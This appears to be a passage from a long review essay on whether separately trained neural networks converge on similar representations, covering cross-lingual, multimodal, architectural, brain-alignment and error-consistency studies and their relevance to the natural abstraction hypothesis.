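In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared language models that were each trained on text in a single language. They used the English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese models from Goldfish, a family of small Transformers with the same architecture and training objective. Each model had its own vocabulary and learned from about 1,000 megabytes of text, adjusted so that every corpus held a similar amount of information.

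Zhou and colleagues gave each pair of models the same sentences in translation. They represented each sentence as one vector, an average that gives later words more weight because the model has processed more of the sentence by then. They computed linear CKA at the last layer, once with the translations matched and once with them shuffled.

| Models and inputs | Matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
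| Nine Goldfish models, whole sentences | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Nine Goldfish models, single words matched across the translations | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Five larger models from different research groups, whole sentences | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The larger models have about a billion weights each and cover English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. They agreed nearly as well as the Goldfish models, so a common training recipe doesn't explain the result. Agreement grew steadily as the Goldfish models' training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Part of that rise occurred between models of equal size, so more text was enough to raise agreement.

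CKA can be high when two models agree only about broad topics, and matching individual sentences is a more demanding test. Researchers had long used rotations to match word vectors across languages, and Zhou and colleagues fitted one to about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences. Among roughly a thousand new sentences, the rotated vector's nearest neighbour was the correct translation 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without the rotation and about 81 per cent with more flexible maps. But the rotation did not reproduce the other model's vectors closely. In a middle layer, for English paired with four other languages, the remaining error was 79 to 93 per cent as large as the target vectors. The matching score therefore overstates the agreement, as it does for Dar's translations between text encoders.

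Zhou and colleagues also tested whether one model could use another's vectors. For example, the English model read "The capital of France is" while the German model read the German for "The capital of Japan is". They replaced the German model's vectors for "Japan" with the English model's rotated vectors for "France", and checked whether the German model now gave Paris a higher probability. Across five target languages, the swap worked in 66 to 85 per cent of cases. The target model's own vectors worked in 76 to 98 per cent of cases, and random vectors in about 50 per cent. They had derived the rotation from whole sentences, so its success on a single word in mid-sentence is good evidence that it carries usable content from one model to the other.

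The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, which is too strong. The test counts a success whenever Paris becomes more likely than before, even if Tokyo remains the top prediction. The researchers also chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each target language.

### What the separate corpora still share

If the French corpus contained a lot of English, that text might explain why the French model agrees with the English model. Zhou and colleagues ran a language-identification program on 5,000 lines of each corpus. In the eight non-English corpora of the main comparison, it identified at most 0.1 per cent of the lines as English.

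This check can't detect translated text, because an English news report translated into French counts as French. It also doesn't address shared topics. Newspapers in Paris and Tokyo cover the same wars and football tournaments, and French and Japanese encyclopedias describe the same planets and composers, so two corpora can record many of the same facts without sharing a sentence.

Differences between language pairs suggest that such overlap could matter. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64, and across all 36 pairs agreement fell as the languages' grammars became more different (a rank correlation of −0.64). Grammar itself may cause this, since a sentence's vector reflects its form as well as its meaning. But speakers of related languages also tend to live near one another and share news and culture. Geographic distance was also a significant predictor of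 agreement, and Zhou and colleagues did not try to separate its effect from that of grammar. Their experiment shows that models trained on different sentences can agree, though the training texts may still need to cover the same topics.

### Shared examples and shared information

Training new networks gives more control over how the data varies. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks on the same classes of image and varied how many training images each pair shared. They did the same with autoencoders and small language models. In nearly all cases, CKA rose with the proportion of shared examples. However, even pairs that shared no examples were trained on data from the same source, such as CIFAR-10. The experiment therefore measures the effect of sharing examples when the kind of data is already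 the same.

Two networks can also see the same events but receive different information about them, as with a picture and its caption. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, varied this directly with artificial data. Each example has some features that both inputs contain and some that only one contains:

$$x_1 = [x_r, x_{u_1}], \qquad x_2 = \phi([x_r, x_{u_2}]).$$

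Here $x_r$ is the shared part, and $x_{u_1}$ and $x_{u_2}$ are the private parts. The function $\phi$ scrambles the second input without losing information, so the two inputs look different even when they contain the same facts. One network learns to predict a label from $x_1$ and another from $x_2$. The label always depends on the same number of features, but the experiments vary how many of these are private.

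The highest CKA that any pair of networks reached fell as the private share grew. A simple case shows why. Suppose each network represents $r$ shared features and $u$ private ones, all uncorrelated and equally strong. Only the shared features contribute to the numerator of linear CKA, so

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{r}{r+u}.$$

The score is 0.75 with six shared features and two private ones, and 0.25 with two shared and six private. Either network could raise the score by ignoring its private features, but it would then predict the label less well.

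When the inputs shared most of their relevant features, networks deep enough to undo the scrambling $\phi$ agreed more. Extra depth still improved accuracy when most of the features were private, but it no longer reliably raised agreement. This supports the weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which the information that two inputs share limits how far their models can converge.

The evidence from real pictures and captions is harder to interpret. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues took the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and the models that Huh and colleagues had used, deleted random characters from the captions and replaced random pixels with noise. The highest agreement fell as the damage increased. At 5 per cent damage, better language models still agreed more with the vision model DINOv2, but at 25 and 45 per cent this correlation had largely disappeared. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues describe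 the damage as an increase in unique information, but deleting characters mostly removes information that the caption shares with the picture and adds nothing specific to the caption. The deletions also produce misspelt text of a kind that is rare in the language models' training data, and this too may have degraded their representations.

A comparison of five existing datasets involved no artificial damage to the data. In one dataset, networks identified a digit from a picture of it or from a recording of someone saying it, so both inputs contained the answer. Networks that agreed more were also more accurate, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97. The other four datasets, on emotion, sentiment, humour and sarcasm, consist of videos with pictures, sound and words. Their correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53. A speaker's tone may reveal sarcasm that the words alone don't, and there is no reason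 to expect a network that learns to use the tone to resemble one that receives only the words.

### The same pictures with different labels

In principle, it is easy to change the objective without changing the data, because one picture can have several labels. Li, Vu and colleagues created pictures that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour. They trained pairs of networks on the same pictures and varied how much the two networks' tasks overlapped. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each named two properties, one of them shared. At the highest, both named all three.

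Across their experiments, networks with more similar tasks generally had more similar representations, and agreement was strongest when both task and data overlapped. This supports Huh and colleagues' argument that sharing tasks makes models more alike. But the number of classes rose with the overlap, from 8 or 10 at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. A network that distinguishes 800 combinations of shape, digit and colour must represent all three, whatever the other network does. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from more detailed labels rather than a shared task. One could separate the two effects by comparing a pair of networks that both name ten digits with a pair in which one names ten digits and the other ten colours.

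For large pretrained models, the best-known evidence on objectives is *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024). It covers 64 vision models and 23 image datasets, ranging from ordinary photographs to medical scans. Each model had learned from class labels, by self-supervision, or by matching images with text.

The title refers to consistency, which is different from agreement. Suppose that on ordinary photographs, model A is more similar to model B than to model C. Consistency means that the same is true on pictures of flowers or on medical scans. To measure it, the researchers computed linear CKA for every pair of models on each set of images, and then correlated these scores between two sets. If $s_P$ and $s_Q$ are the lists of scores on image sets $P$ and $Q$, the consistency is

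$$\rho(s_P, s_Q).$$

Three pairs of models that score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on one set and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on another have a perfect consistency of 1, although the models in each pair agree much more on the second set.

The correlation averaged 0.76 over all pairs of image sets. It was highest when both models were self-supervised, and lowest when one model had learned from labels and the other from images with text. Architecture made little difference, and model size only slightly more. However, the models most similar to each other were those trained on images with text, whatever their architecture.

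One possible explanation is that models trained with labels or text learn particular categories, which fit some image sets better than others. The paper offers another explanation, that the researchers may have taken the self-supervised models' vectors from a layer further from the output, where the vectors depend less on the task.

The effects of the data are also hard to separate from those of the objective. Only models trained on images with text used the very largest datasets, and none of those models used ImageNet. All the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, learned from labels. The researchers acknowledge this overlap. They also excluded models trained on specialised or synthetic images from the main comparison, and in a separate test, training on less varied data noticeably affected consistency. The finding that data matter less than the objective therefore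 applies to models trained on large, varied datasets.

In the same study, many pairs of models classified ImageNet images well but had quite different representations, which complicates the claim that all strong models are alike. On datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers, pairs of accurate models nearly always had similar representations. This is likely because a varied dataset offers more clues. A network can recognise a boat by its hull or by the water around it, but it has fewer ways to tell two kinds of flower apart.

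Changing the objective can greatly affect agreement between networks even when the data stay the same, as it did for the contrastive networks of Shi and colleagues. However, training on different tasks does not always prevent agreement.

### Attention or a running summary

Nearly all the language models in these comparisons are Transformers. The clearest test of architecture so far compares them with Mamba, a state-space model that keeps a running summary of the text. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz chose pairs of models that split text into the same tokens, including Pythia, a Transformer, and Mamba, with 1.4 billion weights each. Both learned to predict the next token in the Pile, a collection of English text, so they differ mainly in architecture.

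A third model, Jamba2, shows that attention is largely responsible for the single direction that dominates in Transformers but not in Mamba. Jamba2 alternates between attention and Mamba layers, and one direction became more dominant after each attention layer and less dominant over the Mamba layers that followed. Since this happens inside one network, differences in training data can't explain it.

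The dominant direction seems to hold little factual knowledge. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained simple classifiers to read facts, such as a person's occupation, from the representations. When they limited the classifiers to the same number of dimensions, accuracy was similar for both architectures. Removing the directions with the most variation also lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both. Architecture can change the geometry considerably without much effect on what a simple classifier can recover.

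Agreement also depended on the text. On general web text, linear CKA between the best-matching layers of Pythia and Mamba averaged 0.52. On sentences about a single relation, such as the continent a place belongs to, it averaged 0.78. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz interpret this as agreement within individual concepts. But they took each vector from the last token of the answer, and a relation such as continent has only a handful of possible answers. Both models may just put every "Europe" in one cluster and every "Asia" in another, which would be enough for a high CKA. Comparing only sentences with the same answer would test whether the models also agree about finer differences.

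### When transfer fails

A smaller experiment had a less favourable result. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) used four models from different companies: Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5. The first three are decoders, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. He took FLAN-T5's vectors from its encoder, which reads a passage in both directions.

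He trained a small network to convert one model's vector for a question into another's. He then checked which of 20 questions the converted vector was closest to. For three pairs of decoders, it was the right one in 45 to 50 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent by chance. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the result was 5 per cent, the same as chance. He also inserted converted vectors into a model while it was generating text, and checked whether the text was closest to the original question. This worked in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, compared with none when he inserted the vector of a different question. It never worked in the two pairs where Mistral received the vector.

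These results don't isolate the effect of architecture, because FLAN-T5 also differs from the decoders in its training data and objective. Mistral is a decoder like Phi-3, so the difference between encoders and decoders can't explain why transfer to Mistral failed. Cárdenas Piepereit lists other possible causes, including the choice of layer and the use of reduced numerical precision for some models. The one success has a *p*-value of 0.047 after correction for multiple tests, and AI agents wrote the code and did the statistical analysis, so an independent replication would be valuable.

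His direct comparison of representations is also inconclusive. CKA in the middle layers was 0.16 to 0.42 between decoders and at most 0.11 between a decoder and FLAN-T5, which suggests that architecture matters. But untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 scored about 0.81, far more than the trained ones, because a few very large values distorted the measure. Trained networks did score higher than untrained ones on nearest-neighbour overlap, but the range for pairs of decoders overlapped with the range for pairs of a decoder and FLAN-T5.

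Cárdenas Piepereit also tested what kind of meaning the models capture, using 12 pairs of related concepts and 12 pairs of synonyms with dissimilar spellings. He checked whether each model placed the members of a pair unusually close together. Qwen2 and Mistral did so for related concepts at every layer he tested, FLAN-T5 only at its first and last layers, and Phi-3 was borderline at most layers. Only Mistral did so reliably for synonyms.

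He concludes that the agreement is more consistent with shared statistics about which words occur together than with a deeper understanding of meaning. This is plausible, since "doctor" and "hospital" often appear in the same text, while a writer who has used one synonym may not need the other. But the test covers only twelve pairs and treats each model separately, so it doesn't show which of these relations produces the agreement between models. Showing that would require removing the influence of word statistics and measuring the agreement again, as Murphy and Brostow did for their directions.

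### Molecules, materials and proteins

Texts and photographs record what people chose to describe or photograph. Models of matter learn from different data, so comparing them could show whether convergence extends beyond everyday human subjects. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares 59 of these models on five datasets (two of molecules, two of materials and one of proteins). Models with different input types, training tasks and architectures had significantly aligned representations.

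The models can take very different inputs. One may receive ethanol as the string CCO, which lists two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom and leaves the hydrogens implicit, while another receives the positions of all nine atoms in space. Other models in the comparison take protein sequences, protein structures or ordinary language.

Many of the models are interatomic potentials, which predict the energy $E$ of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. In a conservative model, the force on atom $i$ follows from how the energy changes when that atom moves:

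$$F_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the atom's position. Direct models predict the forces separately and need not obey this law. Some models are also equivariant, meaning that if one rotates a molecule, the predicted forces rotate with it. Others have to learn this from examples. Agreement between these designs is informative because they have different amounts of physics built in. According to the paper, the potentials also became more alike as they became more accurate.

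On structures similar to the training data, the accurate models agreed closely and the weak ones differed. On very unfamiliar structures, nearly all the models produced similar representations that carried little information. Their agreement on unfamiliar structures is not a sign of shared knowledge. If several models encoded only which elements an unfamiliar crystal contains, they would group crystals alike without representing how the atoms are arranged.

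Even on familiar structures, the models' training data may have a common source. Most interatomic potentials learn from simulations based on density functional theory, an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave. The method has systematic errors; its simpler versions, for example, describe the weak attraction between separate molecules poorly. Two potentials trained on such simulations can agree because both have learned the same error. Different datasets use different versions of the method, which makes identical errors less likely, but the underlying approach is the same. Protein models depend less on these simulations because they learn mainly from the sequences of living organisms and from measured structures. The most useful comparison would be between potentials trained on simulations and models of the same materials trained only on laboratory measurements.

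### Which combinations remain untested

| Study | Kept the same | Varied | What happened to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Goldfish models | Architecture, objective, amount of text | Language and texts | High, but lower for languages with dissimilar grammar |
| Li, Vu and colleagues, shared examples | Architecture, task, source of the data | Share of training examples in common | Rose with the share |
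| Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, artificial data | Label and number of relevant features | Information that only one input contains | Its maximum fell as private information grew |
| Li, Vu and colleagues, shared task | Architecture and pictures | Labels, and with them the number of classes | Rose as the tasks became more similar |
| *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* | Only the modality (images) | Objective, partly mixed with training data | Its pattern across image sets depended mainly on the objective |
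| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, Pythia and Mamba | Text, tokens, objective | Attention or a running summary | Neighbours largely matched, but the overall shape did not |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | General domain (text) | Architecture, data and size, and for FLAN-T5 the objective | Retrieval worked for three of four pairs, steering for one of three |
| *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* | Subject (matter), and often the type of simulation | Input format, task, architecture | Significant, but uninformative on very unfamiliar structures |

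None of these studies removes all three shared ingredients (architecture, objective and topics) and then restores them one at a time. Researchers could start with a Transformer that predicts the next word of Japanese text and a Mamba model that learns from Swahili text by a contrastive objective. The two corpora would contain no translations of each other and would cover different events and subjects. The researchers would then compare the models on translated sentences, using lists of neighbours short enough to test fine distinctions. Further pairs would share only the architecture, only the objective or only the topics, and then two of these at once. If even the first pair agreed closely, none of the three ingredients would be necessary for that agreement, and the main thing the models still had in common would be that people wrote both corpora.

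## Agreement with human brains and judgements

The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that different learners share concepts and that humans use these same concepts. Comparing networks only with each other cannot test the second claim, so researchers compare them with brain recordings and people's judgements.

### Comparing a network with a brain

Researchers give a network and a person the same pictures or text. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows where brain activity occurs by measuring blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head and shows when activity occurs more precisely than fMRI does.

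The usual method is an encoding model, which predicts the brain's responses from the network's representation. If $X$ holds the network's vectors for $n$ inputs and $Y$ the responses of the voxels to the same inputs, one fits a linear map

$$\min_W \lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to inputs left out of the fitting. The alternative is RSA, which fits no map and correlates the distances between inputs in the network with those in the brain.

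An encoding score depends only on whether the network contains what the voxels respond to, so the network can contain much more without lowering its score. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that both methods also compare whole populations of neurons and disregard what single neurons respond to.

### The dimensions that many networks share

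*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined whether the parts of a representation that recur across networks also match the brain. The study split each layer into its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. A component's universality is the median correlation when predicting it from each of the other networks. Its brain similarity is the average correlation when predicting it from the fMRI responses of eight people to the same 872 photographs. Components that the brain lacks therefore count against a network, unlike in the usual method of predicting brain responses from the network.

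| Networks compared | Components | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | Same, allowing for the component's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with different seeds | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 with different training tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most components were neither universal nor brain-like, but a small group was both. Universality and brain similarity are correlated partly because components with large variance tend to score well on both, and controlling for rank roughly halves the correlation. The correlation is highest in untrained networks, so it is not enough to show that learning produced the match. Better evidence for learning is that the most universal components had much higher brain similarity in trained networks than in untrained ones, where they mainly represented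 features such as broad gradients of brightness.

In a late layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the hundred most universal components grouped photographs into people, sports, animals and food. Distances along these components correlated at 0.37 with distances between the meanings of human captions. For the hundred least universal components, the correlation was zero. A LessWrong post about the paper called the result "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

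Chen and Bonner also reduced each trained network to its ten or five most universal components, and the network's RSA score with the visual cortex rose slightly. This could mean that the brain and the networks share only a few dimensions, or that RSA is sensitive to only a few. Han (2025), in *Behavioral relevance high dimensional neural representations*, cites recent work that found that brain representations extend far beyond the few dimensions people can interpret, and that methods that weight dimensions by variance capture only a limited part of them. Chen and Bonner's result is therefore good evidence of agreement on broad categories such as food and animals, but weak evidence about finer categories.

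Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, selected inputs instead of dimensions, looking for sentences and images on which models agree strongly or weakly. According to *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), models and brains also diverged on the inputs on which the models disagreed most. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that networks resemble brains because both converge on the same representations. That inference requires ruling out inputs that are ambiguous or hard to make out, since these could lower every kind of agreement at once.

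The strong version of this view holds that human brains share whatever networks have in common and lack whatever is specific to one network. Bonner, Hosseini and Brian Cheung, one of the researchers behind the Platonic hypothesis, defended it in *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations*, a debate at the CCN conference in August 2025. According to the debate's abstract, if the view is right, neuroscientists have no reason to rank networks by how well they match the brain. Chen and Bonner's own data are less clear-cut, because many components had intermediate scores on both measures. They also warn that universality depends on which networks are compared. If researchers trained every network in a set to count red pixels, that count would be universal in the set but have little in common with the brain.

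### Dimensions that people can name

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied 162 vision models using 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they approximated the table of similarities $S$ between photographs by

$$S \approx WW^\top, \qquad W \ge 0,$$

where each of the 50 columns of $W$ is a dimension that gives every photograph a strength of zero or more. They matched the dimensions of every two models one to one and scored each dimension by its average agreement with its partners, corrected for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions recur imperfectly.

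Mahner and colleagues then showed people the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions. The raters found no common theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. In 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared an object or concept, sometimes along with a similar appearance. This supports the claim that humans also recognise what models share.

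The evidence from behaviour is weaker. In a separate experiment, people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted their choice 42 per cent of the time and the less universal half 37 per cent, a statistically reliable difference. Guessing would give 33 per cent. The less universal dimensions also contributed as much to the models' similarity tables as the universal ones, so a large part of how these models organise objects is neither shared nor easy for people to interpret.

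Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models further trained on human similarity judgements, and eight became more universal. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training also improves performance on a range of tasks and on unfamiliar data. One reading is that human judgements help models capture structure in the world. Another is that the 162 models were already clustered around human purposes, so making a model more human moves it towards the middle of the cluster. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours systems suited to tasks people find useful.

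### Size, training and the choice of images

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of one self-supervised vision Transformer, ranging from 21 million to 7 billion weights, to vary size, training length and type of image separately. Three versions of equal size each trained on 10 million images, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells.

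Size, amount of training and type of image each affected how well the models matched the brain, and the largest models trained on everyday photographs matched it best. In the 7-billion-weight model, training raised the average encoding score from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The model reached half its final score after about 2 per cent of training, or some 800 million images. It came to match early visual areas first and took much longer to match the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

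Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, also found that training images matter most to how well a model predicts the brain. Across 224 models, architecture and objective made little difference when other factors were equal.

A learner arrives at human-like representations more readily if its training data show the world from a human point of view. This limits the natural abstraction hypothesis but does not refute it, because a world of cells may have different natural summaries from a world of cats and lorries. Raugel and colleagues also tested every model on everyday scenes and objects, which put the models trained on cell and satellite images at a disadvantage.

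### Language models and the middle layers

For language, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025, 22 of which used encoding models. They reasoned that if the Platonic hypothesis is true and brains represent the same reality, whatever makes models converge should also make them more brain-like.

One study found that models' predictions of brain activity improve with the logarithm of model size. Another found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child to encounter, matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Training models to follow instructions improved the match by 6 per cent on average in one comparison, but made no significant difference in another that controlled for model size. Models that combine text with images or sound often matched brain activity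 better than models that use only one type of input, though not in every brain region.

The review also found that middle layers usually predict brain activity better than final ones, though the best depth varies. OPT models peaked about three-quarters of the way through, LLaMA models peaked earlier, and the speech model Whisper improved all the way to the end of its encoder. López-Cardona and colleagues suggest that middle layers lie closer to the structure of the world, while final layers specialise in the training objective. The pattern also fits the more modest explanation that a language model's last layers have to choose the next token, which a person listening to a story doesn't have to do.

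### Can a regression find a match too easily?

A regression can combine a network's thousands of dimensions in many ways. Schaeffer and colleagues warned in 2024 that such regressions can therefore predict brain activity well even if the network does not work like a brain. Testing on new inputs guards against memorising noise but does not remove this problem, because a large enough set of random features can also contain useful combinations. Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard methods may be too flexible, because many models in their study predicted brain activity about equally well despite clear differences in their representations.

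Lin and colleagues, whose work the review covers, tested the objection by comparing trained language models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width. After they controlled for the number of dimensions, larger models no longer matched the brain better, and training's contribution to the match sometimes shrank as models grew. This undermines the argument from scale more than the claim that models match the brain at all.

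Other results suggest that dimensionality doesn't fully explain the match. The review describes one study in which specific linguistic properties contributed to the match, and another in which part of the match remained after the researchers controlled for word-level information and skill at predicting the next word. Chen and Bonner found much the same pattern when they paired single components one to one, without a regression. In Raugel and colleagues' experiment, training tripled a network's average score without changing its width. These findings show that learning adds something the brain also represents, but they don't show that the network computes it in the same way.

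### Shared mistakes

Researchers can also compare networks with people by their mistakes, without brain recordings. Two observers that fail on the same inputs are more likely to be using similar cues. Shared correct answers are weaker evidence, because any two observers that are always right agree completely, whatever method they use.

Error consistency measures this. Suppose observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both right or both wrong on a share $c$ of the inputs. If their errors were independent, that share would be $c_0 = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, and the score is

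$$\kappa = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}.$$

Two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time would, by chance, be both right or both wrong on 68 per cent of inputs. If the observed figure is 84 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann first used this analysis to compare people with image classifiers in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Convolutional networks of different designs made very similar errors, and so did different people, but the agreement between networks and people was little better than chance. The networks had therefore converged on something that people did not share. In a 2021 follow-up, models trained on far larger datasets made somewhat more human-like errors, though a gap remained. The 2020 result is thus a counterexample from an earlier generation of networks and does not measure how closely current ones agree with people.

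Language models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

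Accurate models could agree on correct answers because they have all found the truth, but their shared errors need another explanation, which could be common training data or questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. People might well choose that tempting answer too, so correlated errors among models count against human likeness only if people's errors differ. Geirhos and colleagues compared models' errors with people's directly, which a study of language models alone cannot do.

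### When a match with humans is expected anyway

Even a close match with people may not show that a concept is natural. Two language models trained on horoscopes will both learn to distinguish Scorpios from Librans, because the distinction helps to predict the text. They will agree with each other and with human usage, although the categories may correspond to nothing in people's characters. The agreement comes from a real regularity in human writing, which both models have learned.

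Bayes' rule shows how much such a match should count:

$$\frac{P(\text{natural} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{not natural} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{natural})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{not natural})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{natural})}{P(\text{not natural})}.$$

As an invented example, suppose a model trained on human text picks up 95 per cent of the natural concepts that people use and 90 per cent of the conventional ones. A match between the model and people then multiplies the odds that a concept is natural by only 1.06. If a model trained without human text or labels picked up 60 per cent of the natural concepts and 10 per cent of the conventional ones, a match would multiply the odds by 6. This is why a model trained without human text or labels is more informative, even though it matches people less often.

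Labels have the same effect as text. Self-supervised vision models train without labels, so their resemblance to the brain is better evidence of convergence, but people still took and selected the photographs. Huh and colleagues also note that evolution shaped human vision for tasks such as separating objects from their background and recognising them, and that engineers train networks for the same tasks. Brains and networks may therefore agree because they perform similar tasks, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about learners that perform other tasks.

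The choice of test can hide disagreement too. Many interpretability methods start from a concept that a researcher has named, and Pierucci and colleagues observe that such methods sample the concepts that models and humans share especially efficiently. They also point out that languages draw different distinctions. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. A network could therefore match one language's vocabulary better than another's, although speakers may perceive distinctions their language has no word for.

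Recordings from monkeys help to separate the effects of human naming from those of perception. Mahner and colleagues used their models to predict the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. Models with more universal dimensions predicted this activity better (a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 models), and the more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted it better than the other half. Macaques do not learn the human names for objects that ImageNet uses as labels, so naming alone is unlikely to explain the match. But macaques are primates with visual systems much like ours, and people chose the objects in the photographs.

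## Does convergence support the natural abstraction hypothesis?

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis cite the convergence of neural networks as evidence for it. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concept before they hear its name, and that networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the field, lists the 2024 Platonic paper among the outputs of this research programme. Gyges goes furthest in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that there is only one true map of the world, because there is only one world, and that every system approaches that map as it takes in more information.

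The inference from the experiments to the hypothesis runs through four claims:

1. Separately trained networks have similar kernels.
2. The networks therefore contain the same variables.
3. The world fixes these variables, not something else that the networks have in common.
4. Any capable learner would therefore come to use them.

The experiments provide direct evidence only about claim 1, which holds fairly well for broad categories but often fails for fine detail. Claim 4 is close to the hypothesis itself, which Wentworth summarizes as covering most human concepts.

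### When one learner's latents must translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe a system in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the observations with a latent, $\Lambda_A$ for Alice and $\Lambda_B$ for Bob. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Both agents give every combination of observations the same probability, so $P_A(X_1, X_2) = P_B(X_1, X_2)$.
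- Both latents satisfy mediation, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given either one.

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which makes it a natural latent.

The proof is short in the exact case. Suppose Alice's latent is redundant, so that $\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Given any value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Each value of $\Lambda_B$ therefore determines the value of $\Lambda_A$. For the other direction, Bob may use $X_1$ as his latent, because $X_1$ is constant given its own value and so is independent of $X_2$. Alice's latent must then be a function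 of $X_1$. By the same argument, it must also be a function of $X_2$, so it is redundant.

The first half of the proof requires only that Bob's latent mediates and that Alice's is redundant. It also works approximately. If $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ are the errors in the two conditions, then

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

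Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch. The two batches are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero. They nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is almost fair, so knowing one majority leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

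The bound doesn't cover every kind of error. Real networks always differ somewhat in their predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in the discussion of their paper that translation can fail when the agents' predictions agree only approximately, although they say another version of the theory avoids this. They had also announced a proof connecting this definition to an older, looser one, but withdrew it after finding a fatal flaw. One of them added that anyone trying to apply these results directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused".

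### What a matching kernel leaves open

Similarity studies measure neither mediation nor redundancy. Suppose two networks see pictures of a red die and a blue die, rolled independently, and both represent the two numbers in the same way. The networks' kernels match exactly, but the dice have no natural latent except a constant, because no fact about the roll can be determined from the red die alone and also from the blue die alone.

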